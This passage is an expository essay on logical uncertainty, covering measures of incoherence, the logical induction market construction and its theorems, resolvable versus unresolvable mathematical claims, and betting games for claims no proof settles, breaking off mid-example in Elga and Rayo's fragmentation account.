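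They prove a similar result for learning, under some technical assumptions, and illustrate it with π. A person knows that π begins 3.14159 but doesn't know the sixth decimal digit. A square with its corners on a circle takes up 2/π of the circle's area, so the person can choose points at random in the circle, count how many fall in the square, and update a starting distribution for 2/π by Bayes' rule. The starting distribution is incoherent, because 2/π is a constant, but the incoherence almost surely shrinks towards zero as the points accumulate. After 10^16 points, the person is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the digit is 2, which is correct. An agent that took the amount of computation into account would use a series instead, because random sampling is a very inefficient way to calculate π.

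I. J. Good proposed a way to make this kind of learning coherent. An assistant, whom he called the statistician's stooge, runs the trials but doesn't tell the statistician that the region is a square inscribed in the circle. The statistician can then be uncertain about the region's area in the ordinary way. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it is unclear how to specify exactly which mathematical facts the stooge should hide.

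Their own proposal has a different kind of weakness. For a single arithmetical claim, the version of the measure they recommend for mathematics is the distance between the agent's probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A careful mathematician who gives a true conjecture probability 0.95 has an incoherence of 0.05, while someone who wildly guesses that it is true and gives it probability 1 has none. An agent also can't calculate its own score without knowing the answer. So although the proposal is meant for reasoners with limited powers, it scores them against the truth, regardless of what they could have proved.

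### Who sets the limit?

Seidenfeld and colleagues complain that none of the accounts with weakened rules includes a theory of decision. This matters for the choice of limit, because the probabilities an agent may hold depend on how far it was supposed to look. Hacking's limit is what the agent has proved so far, so a lazy agent and a diligent one are equally blameless. Garber's is propositional logic, however long the agent has to think. Field lets the assessor choose the limit. The measure of incoherence favours more computing whenever it brings the agent closer to the truth, and includes no penalty for computing that would give the agent a reason to stop.

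Gaifman's four conditions don't determine a set of sentences either, but his point about computational effort gives a reason for choosing one. An agent should extend its set when the expected benefit justifies the extra computation. This makes his account the best of these on this question, but working out the expected benefit also takes computation, which would need justifying in turn. Savage suspected that any theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would end in paradox, although he couldn't prove it. The regress is harmless for the primality tests because calculating the value of an eleventh test takes far less computation than running it, and someone who tests many numbers can do the calculation once and adopt a fixed rule.

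The value of further computing is much harder to estimate for Goldbach's conjecture. To decide whether another year's search for a proof is worthwhile, an agent needs a probability that the search will succeed, but there is no known proportion of successes comparable to the 1 in 693. Gaifman's conditions allow almost any value for this probability. An agent can decide when to stop by weighing the resources computing uses only if it already has reasonable expectations about what the computing would show.

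## What does logical induction track?

A proof search with a fixed budget can run out before it finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to a statement that is still unsettled. Gaifman's conditions barely constrain that probability, and logical induction constrains it further through betting. The agent sets a price for every sentence each day, and the prices must not let any fast betting program make unlimited profits at limited risk.

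This standard is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books in two ways. The opponents have limited computing power, and the agent may sometimes lose to them, as long as its total losses don't grow without limit. Someone who paid 20 cents for a ticket on 2^67 − 1 being prime was certain to lose the money, but one such bet doesn't violate the standard.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues set up a market as follows.

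1. A deductive process lists theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set D_n, to which later days can only add. In their standard example, D_n contains every theorem that PA proves in at most n characters.
2. A program calculates the agent's prices. P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that produces its instructions for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The instructions may make the size of an order depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the order.

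Some shares never pay out, because the deductive process never settles their sentences. The criterion is therefore based on what a trader's holdings could be worth. An assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences is allowed on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. Each allowed assignment gives the trader's cash and shares a total value. A trader exploits the market if these totals, taken over all days and all the assignments allowed on each day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

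For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1 in every allowed assignment, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

### Three sentences and one proof

Let A be Gödel's sentence G and B be "PA is inconsistent". PA proves neither A nor B, but it proves "A or B" because it proves that G is true if PA is consistent. Suppose that before the deductive process reaches "A or B", A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents and "A or B" costs 90 cents. The table gives the profit from two trades.

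| Truth assignment | Buy ten A and ten B for $5 | Buy one A and one B, sell one "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −$5 | +$0.40 |
| A only | +$5 | +$0.40 |
| B only | +$5 | +$0.40 |
| Both | +$15 | +$1.40 |

The second trade makes money in every row, without relying on the deductive process. The trader collects 90 cents, spends 50, and holds shares that always cover the one it sold. It can do this because the prices break the rule that the probability of "A or B" is never more than the probability of A plus the probability of B.

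The first trade is risky until the deductive process lists "A or B", which eliminates the first row and makes the trade worth at least $5. If the prices stayed where they were, a trader could repeat the trade every day and exploit the market. The prices of A and B must therefore rise until they add up to at least $1, although no proof of either sentence will ever appear. PA also proves that A and B are not both true, which eliminates the last row. A trader could then profit by selling both sentences if their total stayed above $1, so the total must approach exactly $1.

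The example does not determine how much of the dollar goes to each sentence. The proofs affect the prices only by ruling out combinations of truth values.

### How the algorithm finds prices

Traders' orders depend on today's prices, which must be set so that the traders cannot exploit them. Such prices might not exist. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence X that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought X below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. The continuity rule excludes that trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents. A permitted trader may buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51, but its order must pass through zero at some price in between.

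Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can always find suitable prices. Roughly, the program combines all the traders into one and then chooses prices at which the combined trader cannot gain much.

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and let trader k join on day k. Run copies of it with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, shrinking any order that could lose more than the copy's budget. Multiply the orders of the copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add everything up. The combined trader can never lose more than $2.
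2. Consider a rule for adjusting prices: raise a sentence's price by the amount the combined trader wants to buy, lower it by the amount it wants to sell, and stop at 0 or $1. Since the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices stay the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit.
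3. The exact prices may not be fractions, so search through lists of fractions until one limits the combined trader's profit on day n to 2^(−n) dollars in every truth assignment. Its profit over all days is then at most $1.

Suppose some trader exploited the market. Such a trader never loses more than some fixed amount, so its copies with large enough budgets trade without restriction and their profits grow without limit. Multiplying those profits by a fixed fraction doesn't stop their growth, and all the other copies together lose at most $2. The combined trader's profit would therefore also grow without limit. But that profit never exceeds $1, so no trader exploits the market.

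### Where the prices end up

The main theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor, not just this algorithm. Let T be a consistent theory, and suppose the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the truth assignments that are inconsistent with T.

The first theorem is convergence: for every sentence φ, P_n(φ) approaches a limit, P_∞(φ). If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one. It would gain 20 cents each time while never risking more than 40. (The actual proof replaces these sudden decisions with continuous ones.)

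The limiting prices are also coherent and assign probability 1 to every theorem of T. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear in the deductive process and then buy a share every day at a profit of 10 cents. By Gaifman's result on coherent probabilities, the limiting prices define a probability distribution over the complete, consistent theories that extend T.

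Finally, if T does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if T does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0. The limiting price of every independent sentence is therefore strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence sank towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share once the price fell below 50 cents, another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. There would be no limit to how many shares it could buy, and because T cannot refute the sentence, some allowed assignment would always make each share worth $1.

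The limiting price P_∞(φ) is 1 exactly when T ⊢ φ, which by the completeness theorem is exactly when T ⊨ φ. For independent sentences, the limit is a semantic probability like those of Gaifman and Demski, but the agent reaches it using only a list of proofs as evidence, without having to inspect a model.

Before the limit, the truth assignments need not correspond to models. They respect "and", "or" and "not", but treat a sentence that begins with "every" or "some" as a single unit. An assignment can make "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" true and "7 does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1" false, until the deductive process lists a theorem connecting the two. In Hintikka's terms, these are impossible worlds, and the agent eliminates them as proofs arrive. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proposes, for future work, that probabilities over such worlds might require only that an agent who has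 learned A and "if A then B" can conclude B. Each truth assignment in logical induction already respects that rule.

The limiting probability of an independent sentence also has a positive lower bound. If the shortest program that prints φ has about k bits, P_∞(φ) is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant that depends on the logical inductor but not on φ. Simpler sentences therefore have higher guaranteed minimums, although even these may be tiny. A similar result covers infinite lists of axioms. Suppose T is pure logic with an uninterpreted symbol for "is a member of". If ZFC is consistent, the limiting probability that its first n axioms are all true stays above some fixed positive number as n grows. It would shrink to 0 if each axiom had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true.

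### Prices that run ahead of the proofs

A much simpler program could also become certain of every theorem by pricing each sentence at $0 until it found a proof, then raising the price to $1. The main advantage of logical induction is that it can recognise a pattern among theorems before it has their proofs.

Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on are theorems of T, and a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1. If T instead refutes every φ_n, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

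"Logical Induction" gives the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although T cannot prove this in general. T can prove it for each input n, with a proof that traces the program's run. The sentence saying that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write, even if the run is so long that its result will not appear in the deductive process for a million years. Provability induction still guarantees that, for large enough n, the agent will be nearly certain of this sentence on day n. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy one of these sentences at a low price, wait for its proof, and profit from a pattern that the market's prices did not reflect. The trader can wait because it has only one share at risk at a time.

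"Logical Induction" uses the analogy of the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After enough of them turn out to be correct, Hardy has good reason to trust the next one before he can prove it.

Exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1, even though the agent may still have no idea which output a particular run will give. The same holds for more complicated relations. If a program can list groups of seven sentences quickly enough, and exactly three sentences in each group are true, the seven prices in a group will come to add up to about $3. This meets MIRI's first requirement, that an agent notice logical relations early.

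MIRI's second requirement was that an agent respect frequencies. Consider a sequence of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, with the positions increasing so quickly that the agent has to guess long before it can calculate the digits. Suppose that one in ten of the claims is true, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subset with a different proportion of truths. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents. After the deductive process settles a claim, its price eventually goes to $0 or $1.

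**Calibration.** Suppose that, in a quickly generated sequence of sentences that T either proves or refutes, the nth sentence has a price between, say, 79 and 81 cents on day n for infinitely many n. If the proportion of those sentences that are true settles down, it settles between 79 and 81 per cent. If it never settles down, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often. (The precise theorem gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range, to keep the test continuous.)

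The exception for proportions that never settle is necessary. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. An agent that cannot predict the digit should price every sentence in the block at 50 cents. If the block of a billion is true, at least 90 per cent of all the sentences so far are true. If the next block, of ten billion, is false, the proportion falls to 10 per cent or less. The agent appears badly calibrated after both blocks, though it had no way to do better.

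Calibration is also easy to fake. An agent whose "80 per cent" predictions come true too rarely could make them look calibrated by assigning 80 per cent to some sentences it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result. If sentences are selected by an efficient method and the proportion of truths among them settles down, the prices have no lasting bias on those sentences. Even if the proportion never settles, the average error shrinks to 0 if an efficient program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the agent has to price the next.

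### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program never halts, but PA cannot prove this. A logical inductor over PA comes to expect the program to run past any time limit anyone can specify, but never becomes certain that it will run forever.

Take a program that never halts and any computable function f, however fast it grows. For each n, PA can prove "the program has not halted after f(n) steps" by tracing the run step by step. The proof may be enormously long, but the sentence is short because it can contain a definition of f instead of the number f(n). Provability induction therefore applies, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. PA neither proves nor refutes "the program halts", so the price of that sentence approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1.

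If the program searches for a contradiction in PA, the agent becomes nearly certain that the search will find nothing within f(n) steps, but its limiting probability for "PA is inconsistent" stays above 0. That probability is assigned to non-standard models, so the prices violate the Gaifman condition, as we would expect from Sawin and Demski's theorem. We can't tell from these theorems how small the probability is.

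The agent can learn to trust stronger theories in the same limited way. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove "ZFC has no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols" for each n by checking every shorter string. A logical inductor over PA therefore becomes nearly certain of the nth such claim by day n, even though PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

This result is easy to get by itself, since an agent could assume that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But such an agent would keep trusting an inconsistent theory while the shortest contradiction was too long for it to find. A logical inductor does better when the inconsistent theories follow a pattern. If a program can quickly list a sequence of them, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1. Likewise, if a program can quickly list other programs that all halt, the inductor learns to expect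 each of them to halt, even when it would need far more time to finish running them.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any changes to its prices on finitely many days, even if every price on day 23 is set to 0. They also describe an agent that, on day 17, has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences. It might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second would then give φ a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ.

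The agent also cannot calculate when its prices will become reliable. If a program could name, for each sentence, a day after which the sentence's price stays within 1/8 of its limit, one could calculate every limiting probability to within 1/8 by computing a later price. No program can do this, because the limiting probabilities are coherent and assign probability 1 to every axiom of PA.

This lack of a rate is also why *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* rejects probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. The paper notes that scientists rely on theorems about what happens as a sample grows forever, but they know how quickly the errors shrink and can judge whether a finite sample is large enough. The paper doesn't discuss logical induction, which guarantees convergence and also constrains the prices of unsettled sentences. But those constraints also take effect only after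 an unknown delay, so the objection still applies to an agent that must bet on one sentence today.

The running time is a further problem. The algorithm searches through lists of prices by brute force, and there are about 10^200 ways to price just 100 sentences in whole cents. A better algorithm could reduce the work, but no program can calculate a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. The reason is a version of the sentence X from earlier:

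1. For each n, let X_n be a sentence that is true if and only if its price on day n is below 50 cents.
2. Suppose a program calculated the prices for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. A trader could run the same program and learn the price of X_n before placing its order.
3. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader orders one share, and otherwise it sells one. The order is already fixed when trading starts, so it does not break the continuity rule.
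4. The trader gains at least 50 cents either way. It waits for the deductive process to settle X_n before betting again, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk, and it exploits the market.

A logical inductor must use more computing power than the traders that try to exploit it. This makes the criterion an odd fit for a bounded agent, which could meet it only with far more resources than those traders. Allowing only weaker traders, such as those limited to about n² steps, lowers the requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this would give faster logical inductors that recognise fewer patterns.

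More recent work uses bounded opponents without the full logical induction construction. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes Dutch books by bounded bettors as a training objective for language models, and cites logical induction as a definition of rational belief in terms of unexploitability. The theorems about logical inductors do not automatically carry over to a system trained this way, because they depend on a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit over an unlimited number of days.

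It can also be hard to see why a logical inductor gives a sentence a particular price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the way its algorithm updates beliefs is "not very transparent", and leaves room for a more principled account of individual updates. A new theorem changes what a large collection of traders can afford to bet, and prices change in response. With Bayes' rule, by contrast, one can trace a change in probability to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence.

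The algorithm also has no mechanism for choosing which questions to work on. The deductive process lists theorems in an order unrelated to the agent's needs, and the traders bet on whatever sentences their programs select. Nothing in the algorithm implements Gaifman's suggestion that an agent weigh the effort of a calculation against its benefit. An agent that must know by tonight whether a particular number is prime cannot direct the market to concentrate on that number.

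## How should an agent treat claims that no proof will settle?

A logical inductor sets a price for shares in every sentence, including sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute. Shares in those sentences never pay out, so it is unclear what their prices mean and whether an agent needs them.

### Claims that computing would settle

In 2018 Alex Mennen, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, distinguished resolvable claims, which a known procedure would settle, from all other mathematical claims. An agent may lack the resources to run the procedure, but it knows that one exists. Resolvable claims include whether a particular large number is the product of exactly two primes, and what the first digit is of Graham's number, which is far too large to write out. The twin prime conjecture is not resolvable, because nobody knows a procedure that is sure to settle it. Mennen would keep the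 name "logical uncertainty" for doubt about resolvable claims and call doubt about the rest "mathematical uncertainty".

A coherent agent that is certain of its axioms already gives probability 0 or 1 to every claim they can prove or disprove, so ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about such claims. It allows doubt about sentences independent of the axioms, but it handles the evidence for them badly. Mathematicians trust Goldbach's conjecture partly because of the cases they have checked, but a coherent agent knew all those cases from the start, so checking them would not change its confidence. Other evidence is not a proof in any formal system. *Algorithmic Complexity of Mathematical Problems*, for example, attributes belief in the twin prime conjecture to the probabilistic distribution of primes. Mennen did not expect anyone to turn all such evidence into an algorithm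 soon.

He also thought an agent might not need one. Physics appears to be computable. If it is, then whenever an agent cannot predict an event only because it lacks some mathematical knowledge, some computation would supply the prediction.

In cryptography, an agent can manage with questions that a finite search could settle. An eavesdropper who tried every key would find the message. The designer of the cipher wants to know whether any efficient method of breaking it exists, where "efficient" describes how the running time grows as keys get longer without limit. The usual axioms might not settle that, but the designer can manage with the narrower question of whether any program below a certain size could break keys of the length actually in use, in a realistic time and with a reasonable chance of success. There are finitely many programs below that size, so one could in principle test them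 all.

Σ1 claims, such as "this program halts", are a borderline case, because PA proves all the true ones but cannot refute all the false ones. Mennen grouped them with unresolvable claims for practical purposes. What happens by next year can depend on whether the program halts by then, but not on whether it ever halts.

This argument is about predicting events, but an agent may also have preferences about an endless future as a whole. *betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* (2023) points out that people may care whether all men are mortal, which no finite stretch of history can settle. Mennen's argument gives such people no reason to be indifferent to whether the claim is true.

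Mennen suggested a market that opens trading in a sentence only once someone has proved that the sentence is resolvable. He hoped that this restriction would allow guarantees about how quickly prices become accurate, which logical induction lacks. But the market could not have traded the four colour theorem, a claim about every possible map, until mathematicians had reduced it to a finite check. The restriction also doesn't avoid the proof that no polynomial-time program can calculate a logical inductor's prices, because that proof uses only sentences about the output of a program that halts, and those sentences are resolvable.

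### Why general claims still help

A reader replied to Mennen that general claims speed up particular calculations. Suppose an agent wants the first digit of the number of ways to arrange 100 objects. There are about 9.3 × 10^157 arrangements, so counting them one by one would take about 3 × 10^132 years, even at a billion billion a second. If the agent knows that n objects always have n! arrangements, it can multiply the numbers from 1 to 100 and quickly find that the first digit is 9.

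One can check any instance of the n! rule by counting the arrangements for that n. But checking instances would never establish the rule for all n, and only the general rule saves the counting. The reader conceded that probabilities might be the wrong tool for general claims, but insisted that an agent must reason about such claims somehow or lose to agents that can.

A related point in the same discussion was that mathematicians often estimate whether a conjecture has a short proof by first asking whether it is likely to be true. One answer was that an agent can treat such judgements as rules of thumb and trust the ones that have predicted resolvable claims well. The judgement then need not be a probability, because no bet on the conjecture's truth could be settled without a way to check it. This answer is plausible, but an agent would still need some sort of opinion about unresolvable claims.

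### When would the bet pay?

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief through betting. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) explains that he required both parties to agree in advance on the circumstances that would decide the bet. The paper divides sentences by what the bettors know and could come to know. A sentence is a fact if the bettors have already decided it, an event if they are sure to be able to decide it later, and inaccessible if they can never decide it.

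Flaminio, Godo and Hosni give every inaccessible sentence the value 0, because a bet that cannot pay out is worth nothing. If proofs in PA settle the bets, both Gödel's sentence G and its negation get 0. A refuted sentence also gets 0, so the price no longer distinguishes false sentences from inaccessible ones.

Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, develops a less drastic version of the idea, building on a remark by Gilbert Harman. A bet on A wins only when someone finds out that A is true. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure of the twin prime conjecture. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone will prove the conjecture if it is true, and a 50 per cent chance that someone will refute it if it is false. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays a dollar if the conjecture is proved is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it is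 refuted is worth 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents. Together they are worth 59 cents, because the agent thinks there is a 59 per cent chance that anyone will ever settle the question.

By the usual rules the prices should add up to a dollar, and the standard Dutch book argument would call this agent irrational. But that argument assumes that one of the two tickets is certain to pay. Weatherson keeps the rule

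P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

and replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not-A" is not automatically true. A bet on "A or B" then pays only when a bet on A or a bet on B does. Weatherson proves that an agent's prices avoid a kind of Dutch book exactly when they obey the resulting axioms.

These prices are sensible for tickets, but they depend on the chance of a proof as well as on confidence in the claim. If mathematicians lost interest in primes, the agent would sell its 54-cent ticket for less, even though it would be just as sure of the conjecture. The same defect is extreme in a market that pays only on a PA proof, where a ticket on G is worthless even to someone who knows that G is true.

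Logical induction avoids this by treating a share in φ plus a share in not-φ as worth $1 whether or not the axioms settle φ, which keeps the sum of the prices right. But if the axioms don't settle φ, a trader who owns only one of the shares collects nothing and can profit only by selling it to another trader.

Another option is to pay bettors according to someone else's opinion. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that may end at random after each forecast and pays nearly all the forecasters according to how well they matched the last forecast. Later forecasters have more information, so the last forecast serves as a substitute for the truth. This could work for a sentence that is independent of PA if a later forecaster might find a proof in ZFC. It is less clear what a later forecaster would know about a sentence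 that no trusted theory settles. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also warns that an ordinary market that pays on its own final price is a bubble, because no underlying value anchors the price.

### A game between a verifier and a falsifier

People can still bet on some claims that no one can settle by a fixed date. For a Σ1 claim, the seller can pay a dollar when someone finds an example. For a Π1 claim, the seller can pay the dollar immediately and take it back if someone finds a counterexample. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) looks for a way to extend betting to claims with more quantifiers.

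Checking a claim on larger and larger finite ranges of numbers can give the wrong answer. Suppose that on day t, a ticket on the claim is worth $1 if the claim is true when only the numbers up to t are considered, and nothing otherwise. The sentence "some x is at least as large as every y" is false, because there is no largest number. But among the numbers up to t, t is at least as large as all the others, so the ticket is worth $1 every day.

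They prove that no cleverer rule of this kind can work. Suppose a program gave every ticket a value each day, and the values approached $1 if the sentence was true and $0 if it was false. A value approaches $1 if for every margin there is a day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1. This definition has three alternating quantifiers, so every arithmetical sentence would be equivalent to one of the same form, which a more detailed version of Tarski's theorem rules out.

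The lemma covers any class of sentences that includes all of Σ4 or all of Π4, but the same problem already arises for Π2 sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture. If a payment rule of this kind worked for every Π2 sentence, rounding each day's value to $0 or $1 would give guesses that change only finitely many times and end up right. No program can produce such guesses for every Π2 sentence, so no such rule exists.

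Their alternative adapts a game that Hintikka used to define truth. A Verifier defends the sentence and a Falsifier attacks it.

1. If the sentence begins with "some", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers and must now defend the claim that at least one of them works.
2. If it begins with "every", the Falsifier names a finite set, and the Verifier must defend the claim for all the numbers in it.
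3. They continue in this way until only a Δ0 claim remains. A calculation then decides it, and the winner gets $1.

The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as its Verifier. In the example of the largest number, if the Verifier names 3 and 8, the Falsifier names 9 and wins. The Falsifier can always win by adding 1 to the Verifier's largest number, and a program can follow this strategy.

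For the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might name 1,000. The Verifier then searches upwards and answers with 1,019, since 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. If the conjecture is true, this search always succeeds, so the Verifier has a computable winning strategy even if nobody can prove that it wins.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a market in which polynomial-time programs trade these positions, and argue that no trader can make unlimited profits. Their main theorem is that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if its Verifier has a computable winning strategy, and $0 if its Falsifier has one. They reason that if the price of a winning position kept falling below, say, 90 cents, a trader could keep buying it, win each game and gain at least 10 cents each time.

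This looks like a large improvement on logical induction over PA. Goodstein's theorem is Π2, and the Verifier can win by calculating the sequence until it reaches 0, so the theorem's price should approach $1. In a logical inductor over PA, the price would converge to less than $1, because PA doesn't prove the theorem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also object that logical induction takes its theory for granted. They want agents to trust formal theories "because formal theories make a lot of money on the market".

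### When a player never moves

The theorem as stated cannot be right if a program calculates the prices. The diagonal lemma gives a Π2 sentence D equivalent to "after every stage N there is a later stage at which the price of D is below 50 cents".

- Suppose D is true. Whatever N the Falsifier names, the Verifier can run the market until the price drops below 50 cents. This is a computable winning strategy, so the price should approach $1. But if D is true, the price keeps falling below 50 cents.
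- Suppose D is false. The Falsifier can win by naming a stage after which the price never drops below 50 cents, so the price should approach $0. But then it would drop below 50 cents after that stage.

The proof has a gap because it assumes every game ends, but the market's rules let a player pass while it works out its move. If D is false, a Verifier searching for a low price will search forever. The Falsifier has the better position but never collects its dollar or its trading profits. Nobody can tell in general whether an opponent needs more time or will never move. A deadline would end the games, but it would also penalize a Verifier whose next pair of twin primes was just far away.

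Even with that repaired, having a computable winning strategy is a stricter condition than being true in N. Consider the sentence "for every program there is a number n such that the program either halts within n steps or never halts". This is easy to prove in PA. If the program halts, let n be the number of steps it takes, and otherwise let n be 0. But if the Verifier could compute, for each program, a finite set containing a suitable n, then running the program for the largest number of steps in its set would decide whether it halts. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so the Verifier has no computable winning strategy.

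The Falsifier has none either, because for any program it names, some number is large enough to beat it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's results imply only that the price of such a sentence converges, and the two acknowledge that they don't know to what value. *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* gives a similar example. Any function from natural numbers to natural numbers has a smallest value, but the player who must say where it occurs has no computable strategy.

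The Verifier could do better if it were allowed to retract its moves. In the halting example, it could begin by naming 0. If the Falsifier showed that the program halts after 97 steps, the Verifier would withdraw 0, name 97 and win. Berardi reports in *Coquand's Semantics of Evidence* that letting players retract each move finitely many times gives an effective game that captures all the truths of classical arithmetic. However, this game would make an awkward bet, because a player who seems to have lost may still be entitled to another move.

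One practical problem is that the price of a sentence may reflect how hard a strategy is to find and run, as well as whether one exists. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market for strategies to deal with this. Another problem is that the 2023 version of the proposal has no results about prices before they converge, such as a price of 10 cents for a claim about a remote digit of π. In June 2026 Pallavi Sudhir still listed these markets as current work.

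### Are new axioms worth believing?

An agent's opinion about an independent sentence can change how sure it should be of a resolvable one. An agent that uses PA may have to decide whether to add Con(PA), the sentence that PA is consistent, as an axiom. The sentence S, which is equivalent to "S has no PA proof shorter than 10^100 symbols", is resolvable in principle, but its proof is short enough for the agent to find only if the agent adds Con(PA). This counts against Mennen's view, on which the agent's opinion of Con(PA) should make no practical difference because PA doesn't settle it.

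Mennen has a good reply, because the agent needs much less than full consistency. If S had a PA proof shorter than 10^100 symbols, one could turn that proof into a contradiction in PA no longer than some fixed power of 10^100. To be confident of S, the agent only needs to believe that PA has no contradiction up to that length. That claim is resolvable, and a logical inductor comes to believe claims like it without ever becoming certain of Con(PA). The advantage of believing Con(PA) is that it covers every length at once, as the n! rule covers every number of objects, so the agent doesn't have to work out a new limit for each problem.

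Some independent sentences are not useful in this way. Set theorists have shown that adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC proves no new sentences of arithmetic, so an agent that adds either one can't prove anything new about whether a program halts or what it prints. The agent might prefer one because it makes set theory more elegant, but it would have no reason to expect better predictions about computations.

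The agent often can't tell whether a proof could settle a conjecture. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, the mathematician John Conway calls claims that set theory neither proves nor disproves "unsettleable", and he considers the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture overwhelming. But if the conjecture is unsettleable, set theory cannot prove that it is, since a proof that a Π1 sentence such as Goldbach's is independent also shows that it is true. An agent that refused to hold opinions about unsettleable claims would not know whether to hold one about Goldbach's conjecture.

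An agent would also lose something by dropping such claims. Suppose a program has to search for two primes that add up to each even number it receives. The programmer needs Goldbach's conjecture to hold only for numbers that fit in the computer's memory. That claim is resolvable, but it covers far too many numbers to check. The best reason to expect the program to succeed on an untested number is the evidence that the conjecture is true of all even numbers.

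## What difference does the choice make to action?

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example in which standard decision theory recommends the wrong action because it does not allow for logical uncertainty. Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson correctly answers a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, Watson has never seen the problem before, and experienced logicians take hours to solve it. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes a tiny bit of effort and is clearly reasonable.

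But if Watson's probabilities are coherent, he already gives the right answer probability 1, because it is a logical truth. He expects to survive whether or not he reads the note, so he sees no benefit in making the effort to read it. If he maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), he must not look. This holds whether his beliefs track truth in every model or provability without a limit, since the two coincide. But if the answer is either "yes" or "no" and a more limited Watson gives each a probability of 1/2, reading the note raises his chance of survival from 1/2 to 1.

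### One agent, several sets of probabilities

The simplest repair is to drop the rule that logical truths have probability 1. Like Hacking's proposal, this would let Watson think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo add that it would be unclear how to evaluate his options. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with their left hand and considers using the ring finger, which is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If equivalent descriptions can have different probabilities, the same action can have two expected utilities.

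Requiring Watson to respect only obvious entailments doesn't work either, because obvious steps chain together just as short proofs do. Elga and Rayo therefore give each agent several probability functions, and the agent's situation determines which one guides its choice. They imagine two people trying to complete an English word with four missing letters followed by MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would agree that it is an English word ending in MT, but only one fills in the blanks. The other has the information when someone mentions the word, but not while working on the puzzle.

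Each of the agent's probability functions is coherent over possible worlds, but in some of those worlds "and", "or" and "not" work differently from usual. The agent can therefore doubt a logical truth. In a given situation, it must treat these words correctly only in the sentences it is attending to. When it attends to new sentences, it learns how the words work in those and keeps that information.

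In a second example, Moriarty offers Watson a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S)) and ((S and W) or W).

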